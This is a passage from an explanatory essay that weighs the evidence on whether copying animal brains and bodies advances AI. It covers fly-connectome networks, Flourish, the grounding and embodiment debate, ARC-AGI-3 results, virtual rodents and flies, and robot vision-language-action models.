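where f depends on the neuron's current inputs and A is a constant. The neuron's response time is 1/(1/τ + f). If τ is 1 second and the input makes f equal to 4, the response time falls from 1 second to 0.2. The neuron can therefore react quickly to some inputs and slowly to others.

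In 2020 the group used a related design to keep a car in its lane. A larger conventional network processed the camera images, and a network of only 19 control neurons and 253 synapses used the output to steer. The small network had four layers, modelled on the worm's path from sensory neurons to motor neurons, but software chose the individual connections between them at random. So this success, like the search algorithm's, isn't evidence that copying an animal's exact wiring helps.

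Hasani, Lechner and others founded Liquid AI in 2023. The company's LFM2 language models, released in 2025, combine short convolutions with ordinary attention. Liquid AI found this combination through an automated search for designs that run well on phones and laptops, so the worm had little influence on the models.

### Networks that copy a fly's connections

Other researchers use the fly's actual connections. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a network from the brain of a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They set each connection's strength from its number of synapses and kept it fixed. Training adjusted only how data entered the network and how its output was read. The network classified 98% of handwritten digits and 58% of the small CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 97% and 52% for a conventional network with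 the same number of trainable weights.

That conventional network had a fixed random layer in the middle but no loops, so the two networks differed in more than their wiring. Yu and colleagues did not test the same looping network with its connections shuffled. The 58% accuracy is also far below what an ordinary convolutional network achieves on CIFAR-10.

They also trained a version of the network on chess. After 10,000 games it solved 59% of puzzles, which they describe as nearly ten times better than transformers of any size. But it used a second, trained network, which received a graph of each position with the moves already drawn in and labelled as legal or illegal. The transformers had to learn how the pieces move from a text description of the board. With a hundred times as many games, the fly-based network improved only to 63%. Another version reached 91.7% and beat a larger transformer,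 but it used a standard chess search that looked six moves ahead.

A good control swaps connections in pairs. If neuron a connects to b, and c to d, the software connects a to d and c to b instead. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs but connects to different neurons.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how a weaker control can mislead. Dhiman compared the motion-detecting network of Lappalainen and colleagues, which uses the fly's wiring, with a randomly wired one. When both started with weights already trained for the fly's wiring, the fly network had an error of 0.514 after five training steps and the random network 0.698. When both started from fresh random weights, the random network's error was 0.002 lower, practically a tie. A network with swapped connections did about as well.

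Dhiman's result doesn't show that the fly's wiring is useless. The networks trained for at most ten steps, too few to learn much. The version with swapped connections was also quite similar to the original, because 250,000 swaps can change at most 500,000 of the 1.5 million connections.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, shuffled the wiring much more thoroughly, leaving about 0.6% of the original connections. They used 25.6 million connections from Berg and colleagues' map of a male fly, and trained the strength of each from a random starting value. One task was to add two numbers whose sum was at most 100. On sums left out of training, the fly's wiring averaged 92.8% correct and the shuffled networks averaged 67.9%.

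In the other task, the network received signals representing sensations on a fly's legs, such as strong pressure on a middle leg followed by weak movement on a front leg. It had to match two sequences of events to their descriptions, which differed only in the order of events. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across four ways of connecting the inputs and outputs, the fly's wiring scored 61.6% and the shuffled wiring 44.2%. In one of those arrangements, the fly's wiring scored 71.4%, while the best of 20 shuffled networks scored 58.9%.

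Compared with the chess result, this is better evidence that a fly's wiring can help with tasks no fly performs. But the tasks are tiny, and the results for addition varied widely, with one run of the fly's wiring scoring 78.8%. The advantage may also come from a simple property of the wiring, its many two-way connections. In the fly, 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with about 0.5% after shuffling. Cho and colleagues propose controls that preserve such properties. If a random network with enough two-way connections does equally well, engineers can build in those connections without using the connectome.

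They also describe earlier results as mixed. In one study, small pieces of the fly connectome performed about as well as random networks overall, but better relative to the total strength of their connections, and they held up better when neurons were lost. These advantages would be more useful for building cheap, robust hardware than for making AI more capable.

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues used the wiring of an adult fly's brain to control a simulated fly body. The controller learned to move with less practice than the alternatives, which included a shuffled version of the wiring, according to Cho and colleagues. But a fly's brain evolved to control a fly's body, so this result is little evidence about other tasks. An abstracted version of the wiring may be more practical for general use. *From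 the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) takes this approach, turning features of the fly's visual circuits into a reusable network for ordinary image tasks.

### Flourish

The largest private investment in searching brain tissue for AI designs is in Flourish, a start-up founded in 2025 by the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, reports that the $500 million round valued the company at $2.5 billion and that about a fifth of the money came from Bezos. Reardon led the early development of Internet Explorer and later co-founded CTRL-Labs, whose technology Meta uses in a wristband for controlling smart glasses with hand gestures.

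Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience lab with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small vertical groups of neurons that many researchers consider a repeating unit of the cortex. According to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026), the founders are looking for the brain's "core algorithm" and want a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts. Deutscher reports that they expect a breakthrough within five years. The company also hopes to offer a model for consumer devices that can learn continuously, and is in talks with a chipmaker.

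RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, part of the publicity around the company, cites Wired in reporting that a fruit fly's network proved ten times more efficient than a transformer, but it doesn't name a study. The closest published match is a paper by Yu and colleagues, whose phrase "nearly 10x better" refers to chess accuracy after 10,000 games, not energy. One of that paper's authors works at Catalio Capital Management, a Flourish investor, so the paper may well be the source, but this is unconfirmed. The tenfold advantage is unverified as a claim about energy.

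Tech Times notes that Flourish has not yet shown a working system that matches its ambitions, and that there may be no single core algorithm to find. More microscopes may not settle whether there is one. The MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex has not yet led to a design that AI companies have widely adopted. Electron microscopes also work only on dead tissue, so Flourish will also have to record from living animals to find out how cortical columns learn.

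## The argument that intelligence needs a body and a world to act in

The makers of simulated flies gave their brain models a body so the models could behave like flies. Some researchers go much further and argue that no system can be generally intelligent without a body and a world to act in. The argument usually combines three claims: that words mean nothing to a system without senses, that a learner has to act in order to understand causes, and that the body performs some functions people credit to the brain. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a language model could fall short on one while doing well on another.

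### Words, senses and meaning

The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who read its output. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated it by asking readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word using only other Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because they know the kinds of thing people talk about, but someone with no first language would only ever get from one unknown word to another.

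Harnad's solution was to connect some of the words to the senses. A neural network would learn which visual features distinguish horses from other things, and "horse" would become the name of that category. It would learn "stripes" in the same way. The system could then learn more words from descriptions. If it were told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

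*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. But a neural network trained only on text seems to be in much the same position. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. He also distinguishes a Turing test of conversation alone from one that also requires a machine to act in the world as people do. A system that did only intellectual work could be an AGI without passing the second test.

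The best-known version of this argument about language models came from the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in 2020. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how one person will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. The deception works as long as the conversation is routine. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

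*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) quotes Bender and Koller's conclusion that a system trained only on linguistic form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" because it can't connect its words to the world. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its answers were useless. Today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly. That doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since Bender and Koller could reply that a chatbot is still like the octopus, only with more text to draw on. But the octopus had overheard only two people's small talk, so the story gives no reason to expect failure from a language model that has read many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons.

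Zador and colleagues make a similar argument with the word "heavy". A child spends months picking things up before hearing the word, so the child connects it with the feel of effort in the muscles and skin. A language model connects it with the words that tend to appear nearby. The two do learn the word differently, but the example doesn't identify a question the model will get wrong. A model that has never lifted anything can still calculate whether a shelf will hold a row of books.

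### What a thinker without senses could think

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, rejects the general claim that thinking requires senses. He considers a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses. It could apparently judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also use concepts such as *cause*, *object* and *exist*, and form a thought such as "something causes my thoughts".

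He does accept some limits. A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*, and perhaps not *walking* or *dancing*. It could also think about a particular thing, such as Barack Obama, only as whatever fits some abstract description. Exchanging text with people would remove that last limit. Their use of the name "Obama" goes back, through other speakers, to Obama himself, so the being could use the name to think about him, much as we think about historical figures we know only from books. Its grasp of *red* would still be partial, like that of a scientist who knows everything about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room.

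Chalmers argues mainly from what we can coherently imagine, which shows at most that a thinker without senses is possible in principle. It doesn't show whether training on text will produce one. He argues that a lack of senses doesn't prove that language models don't think, without claiming that they do. He also offers some practical evidence. The version of GPT-4 that took only text usually scored the same or nearly the same on standardised exams as the version that also took images.

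### Colour without sight

People born blind show how much someone can learn about a sense they lack. In 2021 Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues asked blind and sighted adults how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Both groups thought two bananas probably would and two cars might well not, and they gave similar explanations. They also reasoned alike about kinds of object they had never heard of. But the blind participants agreed less with the sighted ones about the colours of particular things. They seemed to have learned what colour is for and how it varies better than isolated facts about it, though one might have expected language to teach those facts most easily.

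This is good evidence that a person can reason about colour without seeing it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because a blind person still has touch, hearing and a moving body, and may use them to make sense of what other people say about sight.

Language models allow a more extreme test. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings of the same words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not tied to a specific sense or movement, such as how exciting the thing named by the word is. Six measured how much people experience that thing through a particular sense, such as smell, and five measured how much they experience it by acting with a particular part of the body, such as the torso. The models received much the same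 instructions as the people.

People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues judged the models against how closely people agree with one another. For each scale, they checked whether a model's ratings were less similar to a person's than another person's ratings were. The table gives the number of scales on which they did not find the model's ratings to be less similar.

| Model | Not tied to a sense or movement (7 scales) | Senses (6 scales) | Movement (5 scales) |
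|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

All four models did worse on the sensory and movement scales than on the others, as the grounding argument predicts. GPT-4 did worse on movement than on the senses. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on scales related to vision. But images can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4's lead, because Gemini was also trained on images and still fell short on every sensory scale. These models are several generations old, and GPT-4 had already closed much of the gap that GPT-3.5 left.

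*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, mostly on abstract words such as "justice". When the models rated words on 14 named scales, including touch, emotion and movement, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

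The results were very different when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to list what came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings, social life, and associations with other words. They then checked whether models and people used each type for the same nouns. No model's average correlation with people was above 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Their answers also resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's.

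So a model trained mostly on text can contain a good deal of information about how people experience things and still not use it unless prompted. A novelist or a nurse might notice this, but it matters less in law or mathematics, where a model can be useful without associating the same feelings with "justice" as a person does. These studies measure similarity to people, and a less similar system can still perform better, as was the case when vision models were compared with monkey brains.

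### Two kittens on a carousel

A famous experiment supports the claim that learning needs action. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark for their first 8 to 12 weeks, then put them in pairs in a small carousel with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, while the other sat in a basket at the opposite end of a bar and was moved by linkages to match its partner's movements. Both kittens saw nearly the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. They spent the rest of the day in the dark, where both could move freely.

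After some days of this, Held and Hein lowered each kitten towards the edge of a table. The active kittens stretched out their paws just before contact, as normal kittens do, but the passive ones didn't. The researchers also placed the kittens on a narrow bridge across a sheet of glass, with a surface just beneath the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens always stepped off on the shallow side, while the passive ones chose the deep side about as often as the shallow.

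The passive kittens' pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they weren't blind, but they lacked a connection between what they saw and how they moved. They recovered after about two days of running around in a lit room, so the damage was neither deep nor permanent. Attention may also explain part of the result, because a kitten in a basket has little reason to look around. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk about, but had moving toy cars to watch, did learn to avoid a drop.

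The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an animal learns to guide its body by sight most easily when its own movements change what it sees. It does not show whether a kitten could learn other things by watching.

### Why watching can confuse cause and correlation

A more general reason to act is that watching alone may not reveal what causes what. Suppose a learner watches recordings of a lever and a lamp. The lever is down half the time, and the lamp is on exactly when the lever is down. The lever might switch on the lamp, or a hidden timer might move the lever and switch on the lamp at the same time. Both explanations fit the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind won't show which is right.

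The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for what is missing. P(lamp | lever down) is the chance that the lamp is on when the learner sees the lever down, and P(lamp | do(lever down)) is the chance when the learner pushes it down. If the lever works the lamp, then

P(lamp | lever down) = 1, P(lamp | do(lever down)) = 1

If the timer controls both, then

P(lamp | lever down) = 1, P(lamp | do(lever down)) = 0.5

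because the timer has the lamp on half the time, whatever the learner does to the lever. Pushing the lever at ten random moments nearly settles the question. If the lamp is on every time, the timer explanation requires a coincidence with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

Someone has to intervene in the world to find out what causes what, but a learner can learn from another person's intervention. A medical student can learn that a drug works by reading about a trial in which doctors gave it to randomly chosen patients. The internet is full of reports of what happened when people tried things, so text includes the results of interventions as well as passive observations. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen and other DeepMind researchers trained systems only to imitate an expert's experiments. When the researchers then let the systems act for themselves, they could use experiments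 of their own to work out causal relationships that hadn't appeared in their training.

A learner does need to act when nobody has recorded what it needs to know. No book describes how one particular robot's worn left wheel responds to a command. Someone who has only watched good drivers has also rarely seen how to recover from a skid. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator makes an error with probability ε at each step, its expected loss over T steps can grow as fast as εT², because each error may lead to situations the expert never got into. If the imitator could always recover at once, the loss would be only about εT. Practising lets a learner encounter these unfamiliar situations and learn to get out of them.

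Zador and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement-learning agents such as AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, are a partial exception to their complaint that AI learns passively. They note that such agents usually act only in games and simulators. This is a fair point about physical skill, but an agent in a game or simulator still learns by acting.

### Robots without a central plan

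In the 1980s most mobile robots built a detailed internal model of their surroundings, used it to plan a route, and then moved. This was slow, and the plan could fail if someone moved a chair. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different design in 1986, which he called subsumption architecture. It consists of layers, each connecting sensors to motors for one kind of behaviour:

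1. The lowest layer steers the robot away from obstacles.
2. The next makes it wander about.
3. A higher layer picks out distant places and heads for them.

All the layers run at once. A higher layer can briefly override a lower one, but if the higher layer breaks, the robot still avoids the furniture. Brooks and his students later built a six-legged robot called Genghis, which walked over rough ground although no part of its program represented the whole body or planned its steps. Brooks argued that a robot could often do without an internal model because it could keep checking the world itself.

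Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, so his ideas worked well in real homes, but they were much less useful for abstract thought. In a 1991 reply called "Today the earwig, tomorrow man?", the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that many human activities depend on representing things that aren't there to be sensed. Someone planning next month's journey, for example, can't observe next month and has to represent it. Later progress in AI supports Kirsh, because the systems that now plan, prove theorems and write programs came from training large networks on text, not from adding layers to insect-like robots.

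### Legs that walk by themselves

A well-designed body can also make control easier. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described a machine with two legs and no motor, sensor or computer that could walk down a gentle slope. Each leg swung forward like a pendulum, and gravity replaced the energy lost when a foot hit the ground. If the machine has weight mg and walks a distance d down a slope of angle γ, gravity supplies

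E = mgd sin γ

Engineers compare walkers by dividing the energy they use by their weight times the distance they travel. Here the ratio is sin γ, or about 0.05 on a slope of 3 degrees.

In 2005 Steve Collins, Andy Ruina and their colleagues described robots that used the same principle on level ground, with small motors in place of the slope. One of them, built at Cornell University, used about 0.2 units of energy by this measure, roughly the same as a person. They estimated that Honda's ASIMO, which controlled its joints precisely throughout each step, used about 3.2. But ASIMO could stop, turn and climb stairs, while the Cornell robot could do little except walk forwards, so a body designed to make one movement take little energy may make other movements harder.

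Zador and colleagues give examples from animals. Tendons store energy at one point in a stride and release it at another. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and the retina detects edges and motion before it sends anything to the brain. They say that separate teams with separate goals now usually design a robot's body and its controller, and they want engineers to design the two together. This is useful advice for building robots, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a system that reviews contracts.

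### How a fly's nervous system shares out control

The June 2026 map that joins a female fly's brain to its nerve cord lets researchers ask whether animals are organised like Brooks's robots. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how its team traced routes from sensory neurons to "effector" neurons, which drive muscles, glands and internal organs. To estimate how much one neuron could influence another, they imagined feeding a constant signal s into the first and letting it spread until the activity x of every neuron settled. In outline,

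x = Wx + s

Each weight in W is the share of a neuron's input synapses that come from a particular partner. If neuron A supplies 20 of B's 100 input synapses, and B supplies half of C's, a signal of 1 in A gives 0.2 in B and 0.1 in C.

Sensors in the same part of the body had the strongest influence on most groups of effector neurons. The neurons that move the pharynx, for example, depended most on sensors in the pharynx. Since moving the pharynx changes what those sensors detect, the neurons and sensors form a loop. Weaker long-range connections join such loops into groups that seem to serve behaviours such as walking, feeding and escape. The team compares this arrangement to subsumption architecture, because one group can recruit or suppress another.

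Too many neurons also seem to connect the brain and cord for the brain to be simply issuing commands. The team counted 1,316 neurons running down from the brain, more than the 1,031 effector neurons in the whole animal, and 1,849 running up from the cord. If the brain only sent orders such as "walk" or "turn", a few descending neurons might be enough.

The brain regions responsible for learning and navigation had little influence on effector neurons, which control muscles and organs. The team thinks these regions supervise the fly's actions. For instance, pain can teach a fly to associate certain smells with danger. One neuron in the learning centre probably comes to respond to smells the fly hasn't linked to danger, and the wiring suggests that this neuron can then stop the fly from backing away. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who helped lead the work, said in The Transmitter's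 *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* that local loops probably drive most actions.

That conclusion is only probable, because the scores come from wiring alone and ignore whether a connection excites or inhibits. The team stresses that they don't demonstrate that one neuron affects another, and in living worms, wiring predicted such effects badly. The team had also identified the cells on both sides of only 18% of the synapses. A weak connection can still matter a great deal at the right moment, just as a driver's hands steer a car with far less power than the engine supplies. Wilson calls it "kind of a mystery" how the cognitive regions have such a large effect on behaviour through such weak connections.

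The map supports Brooks's ideas about how to control a body more strongly than it supports the view that all intelligence works this way. Wilson doesn't know whether people have more centralised control than flies. If they do, the human abilities that AGI builders most want to reproduce may depend on the part of the nervous system that is least like a fly's.

### Software as a world to act in

A learner without a physical body could also act in a world. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) collects neuroscientists' opinions. In it, Juan Gallego of Imperial College London says part of him believes human-like general intelligence needs a physical body, but he also suggests that a mind in a realistic enough digital world might need only goals and something to interact with. Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University puts more weight on having several senses,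 and thinks AI may struggle to generalise without embodiment.

Developers already train language models to act in software. The model might get a program with a bug, search the files, change some code, run the tests and read the error messages. Suppose it makes eight attempts, and two pass the tests. With a reward R of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25. In a simple form of the method, the software changes each weight w after every attempt by

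Δw = η · (R − 0.25) · ∂ log p / ∂w

where p is the probability the model gave to that sequence of actions. The successful attempts, with a factor of 0.75, become more likely, and the failures, with −0.25, become less likely.

This partly answers another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagined a model trained on all the Java code on the internet, but with no examples of what any program does when it runs. They argued that nobody could reasonably expect the model to work out a program's output, because the output isn't in the code. A model that runs programs and sees the results doesn't have that problem. For that model, the word "loop" is connected to what happens when a loop runs, although this happens inside a computer.

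ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can make sense of an unfamiliar world by acting in it. Its makers, who also created the grid puzzles used to test the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, built a set of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares, tries a move, sees what changes, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A system's score on each level depends on how many moves it needs compared with a strong human player:

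level score = (human moves / system's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that takes twice as many moves gets 25%, so blind trial and error earns very little.

A revised version of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best leading model scored 0.50% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes back its moves. That score would mean about 26% more moves than the human baseline if the model had finished every level with equal efficiency. The model scored 99.9% on a different harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The difference suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in remembering what it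 had already tried.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a system needs a physical body to explore, form a hypothesis and test it. They fit the weaker view that learning benefits from action. The games reward acting well, and the models that improved quickly came from companies that train them with reinforcement learning. But the scores don't show how much that training contributed, because the newer models also differed in many other respects, including size and data, and some of their training tasks may have resembled the games.

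The games also bear on the claim about meaning. A model can't look up beforehand what a coloured square means in a game. It learns that the square is a key or a wall from what happens when it moves there, without touch or smell. This doesn't show that the model fully grasps *red* or *heavy*, which the games can't test.

Results from board games do least to weaken the claim about bodies, because the position doesn't change while the player thinks and the squares don't slip, bend or break. Engineers who want a robot to carry a full cup across a room still have good reason to study tendons, fingertips and a fly's local feedback loops. If AGI means intellectual work only, defenders of embodiment have to show that a body improves reasoning about things other than movement. Researchers could test that by giving two copies of a model the same amount of interactive training, one in software tasks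 and the other in a simulated body, then comparing them on problems in law, medicine and mathematics.

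## Machines that learn by acting in simulated and real bodies

In 1988 Hans Moravec noticed that engineers could far more easily program computers to play chess and do calculus, which people find hard, than to walk or catch a ball, which people do without effort. In their October 2026 draft, Zador and colleagues argue that this observation, known as Moravec's paradox, still holds, with medical licensing exams replacing chess as the example.

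Moravec thought movement and perception are hard to engineer because they are the product of long evolution and now work without people noticing the effort. If he is right, animals have many useful design features that engineers have not yet copied. Zador and colleagues add that a robot has to act continuously on noisy, partial information, handle unfamiliar objects, and cope with mistakes it can't undo, such as dropping a plate.

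A shortage of training data may also explain why robots lag behind language models. People had put trillions of words online before anyone trained a large language model, but nobody had recorded what people's hands feel and do on a similar scale. If data is the main thing robots lack, they should improve as companies collect more of it, whether or not anyone studies animals.

### What the embodied Turing test asks for

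Zador and colleagues proposed an embodied Turing test in 2023. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of the living animal. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They suggested starting with worms and working up through flies, fish and rodents to primates. Almost all animals move towards things such as food and away from threats. More sophisticated skills include combining information from different senses, finding the way back to a familiar place, and weighing a reward against a threat. Even worms have most of these skills to some extent, and fish and mammals elaborate and combine them.

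Researchers would score a machine by comparing its behaviour with that of the real animal, which cameras and tracking software can now record in three dimensions. Different groups might test motor control, memory or social behaviour, using shared standards so that their results could be compared. The paper doesn't specify how many behaviours a machine must reproduce to pass, or for how long and how closely. A strict version of the test would also fail a machine that outperformed the animal, for example by building better dams than a beaver.

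Zador and colleagues expect this to lead to human-level AI partly because animals share most of their core skills. Species quickly evolve the skills they need for a new environment, which suggests that those skills build heavily on the shared ones. A system that faithfully reproduced one species might therefore be easy to adapt to reproduce another, even humans. This last step is the weakest part of the argument, because evolution adapted existing animals, with their genomes and ways of developing, and an engineer who has copied only a mouse's behaviour may have nothing comparable to adapt.

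### A rat that imitates rats

The virtual rat in Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, has a realistic skeleton in a physics simulator and an artificial neural network for a brain. The team, from Harvard and DeepMind, filmed real rats with six cameras and trained the network to copy them. Fifty times a second, the training loop goes through these steps:

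1. The network receives the state of the virtual body and the positions that the real rat took over the next fraction of a second.
2. It chooses a turning force for each of 38 joints.
3. The simulator works out how the body moves.
4. Software compares the result with the real rat's movement and gives a reward.

One part of the reward depends on the horizontal distance d between the two animals' centres of mass:

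r = exp(−100 d²)

An error of 5 centimetres earns a reward of 0.78, and an error of 20 centimetres earns only 0.02. Other parts of the reward depend on matching joint speeds, paw positions and the direction the body faces, and one discourages excessive force. Reinforcement learning then makes rewarded actions more likely.

The training clips totalled about 70 minutes. The trained network could also imitate movements it hadn't practised, so the team ran it on all 607 hours of their recordings, restarting it whenever it drifted too far from the real rat.

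Electrodes had recorded 1,249 neurons in a part of the rats' striatum involved in movement and 843 in their motor cortex throughout. Aldarondo and colleagues tried to predict when these neurons fired, first from the real rat's joint angles, speeds and forces, and then from the activity inside the virtual rat's network. The network's activity predicted the firing in both regions better, even though the virtual rat's movements differed slightly from the real rat's.

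The network computes what engineers call an inverse dynamics model:

action = g(current state, desired state)

The two brain regions plausibly help to compute something similar. Networks trained for other tasks, such as predicting the result of an action, matched the neurons less well. Changing the mass of the virtual body or its head often worsened both the imitation and the match with the brain. Networks that imitated better also resembled the brain more. In vision models, that relationship disappeared once the models became very accurate, and the same could happen here.

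This was a success for neuroscience, achieved with methods from AI and control engineering. The network was not wired like a rat's brain. It also didn't have to decide what to do, because the recordings specified where it should go next, so such a virtual rat is still far from passing an embodied Turing test. Aldarondo and colleagues suggest reusing these networks as low-level modules in systems that choose their own actions.

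The researchers found one property that a robot builder might want. The virtual rat's neural network contained random noise and had learned to allow more of it where it least disrupted the current movement. When the team spread the noise evenly or reversed the pattern, the virtual rat imitated less accurately and failed more often. But control theorists had already proposed this principle, and the network learned it through training, so a builder wouldn't have to copy it from a rat.

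### A fly with a realistic body

Researchers at the Janelia research campus and DeepMind took a similar approach in Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*. They took a fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and rebuilt them in simulation as 67 body parts that can move in 102 ways. They added sticky feet and a simplified model of the air around the wings. Simulating 10 milliseconds of flight took 421.5 milliseconds on one processor core, so the team trained the controllers on many processors at once.

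The walking controller learned from about 64 minutes of real walking, and the flight controller from only 43 seconds of real flight. Training in the simulator took about a billion steps for walking and 100 million for flight. In flight, a fixed program beats the wings and the network adds small corrections. These corrections are enough for sharp turns because large accelerations need only slight changes to the wingbeat in both real and simulated flies.

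Both controllers follow commands about where to go. The team then froze the flight controller and trained a second network to steer it using input from simulated eyes. The fly learned to keep a steady height over bumpy ground and to follow a winding trench. In 2023 Zador and colleagues recommended this kind of hierarchy, in which lower levels handle details semi-independently, as a principle from neuroscience. But programmers also routinely reuse working parts, so the result doesn't show that the idea had to come from studying animals.

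The virtual fly's controllers are ordinary neural networks that don't reproduce the fly's wiring. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024), which describes an early version, reports that the team hoped to replace the trained network with the connectome of the nerve cord. Until someone does this, the model is more useful for studying bodies than brains.

A body's physical properties can make learning easier. In *Musculoskeletal Simulation of Limb Movement Biomechanics in Drosophila Melanogaster*, Ozdil and colleagues trained simulated fly legs with different passive joint properties and found that stiffness and damping helped them learn to imitate movements. A robot designer could use that finding without knowing how a fly's neurons work.

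### How a robot turns words into movement

Real robots cannot practise a billion times, so their builders start from networks already trained on images and text. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces motor commands. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with RT-2, which represents movements as tokens, just as it does words.

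RT-2 cuts each camera image into patches, then turns the patches and the words of the instruction into lists of numbers. A transformer processes these lists together and outputs a short string of tokens, as a chatbot would. One token determines whether the robot continues, three determine how far the gripper moves, three determine how it rotates, and one determines how far it opens. The robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

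Each movement has to fit one of 256 tokens. If a can range from a_min to a_max, its token is the whole-number part of

256 × (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)

If the gripper can move up to 5 centimetres either way and 256 tokens cover that range, moving it 2 centimetres forward is 7/10 of the way along, which gives 256 × 7/10, or token 179. Training uses the same loss as a language model, which penalises the network for giving the demonstrator's token a low probability. DeepMind trained RT-2 on web images and text together with robot demonstrations, so that it would learn to move while keeping its ability to recognise objects.

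Training on web data helped RT-2 handle unfamiliar objects and surroundings, where it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It could pick up a rock when asked for something to use as a hammer, although no demonstration had shown that. The web data helped it choose the object, but it learned how to move only from the robot demonstrations and couldn't make movements that were missing from them.

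Choosing one token at a time is slow and makes movement jerky. In 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence released π0, which produces a whole sequence of up to 50 movements at once. It starts with random numbers A and improves them in ten steps:

A ← A + 0.1 × v(A, images, instruction)

Here v is a network trained to point from noise towards a demonstrated action. If one random number is −1 and the right value is 0.5, an ideal v outputs 1.5, so each of the ten steps adds 0.15, and the last reaches 0.5. This technique, called flow matching, came from research on generating images.

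Some robot designs refer to the human mind. Nvidia's GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, combines a slow module that interprets the scene with a fast one that moves the body. Nvidia compares the two to slow and fast human thinking. Engineers would have good reason to separate them anyway, because a large network is too slow to control a hand directly. Showing that the analogy contributed anything would require the kind of matched control that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model failed.

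### Unfamiliar rooms and the effect of more data

If a shortage of data explains Moravec's paradox, robots should improve when they are trained in more places. Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2024 with small models, each trained for a single task. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance in new places with new objects followed an approximate power law in the number of training environments and objects. Adding environments and objects helped much more than adding demonstrations in the same setting, which hardly helped once there were enough. Four people could collect enough varied data in one afternoon for robots to succeed at two tasks about 90% of the time in unfamiliar surroundings.

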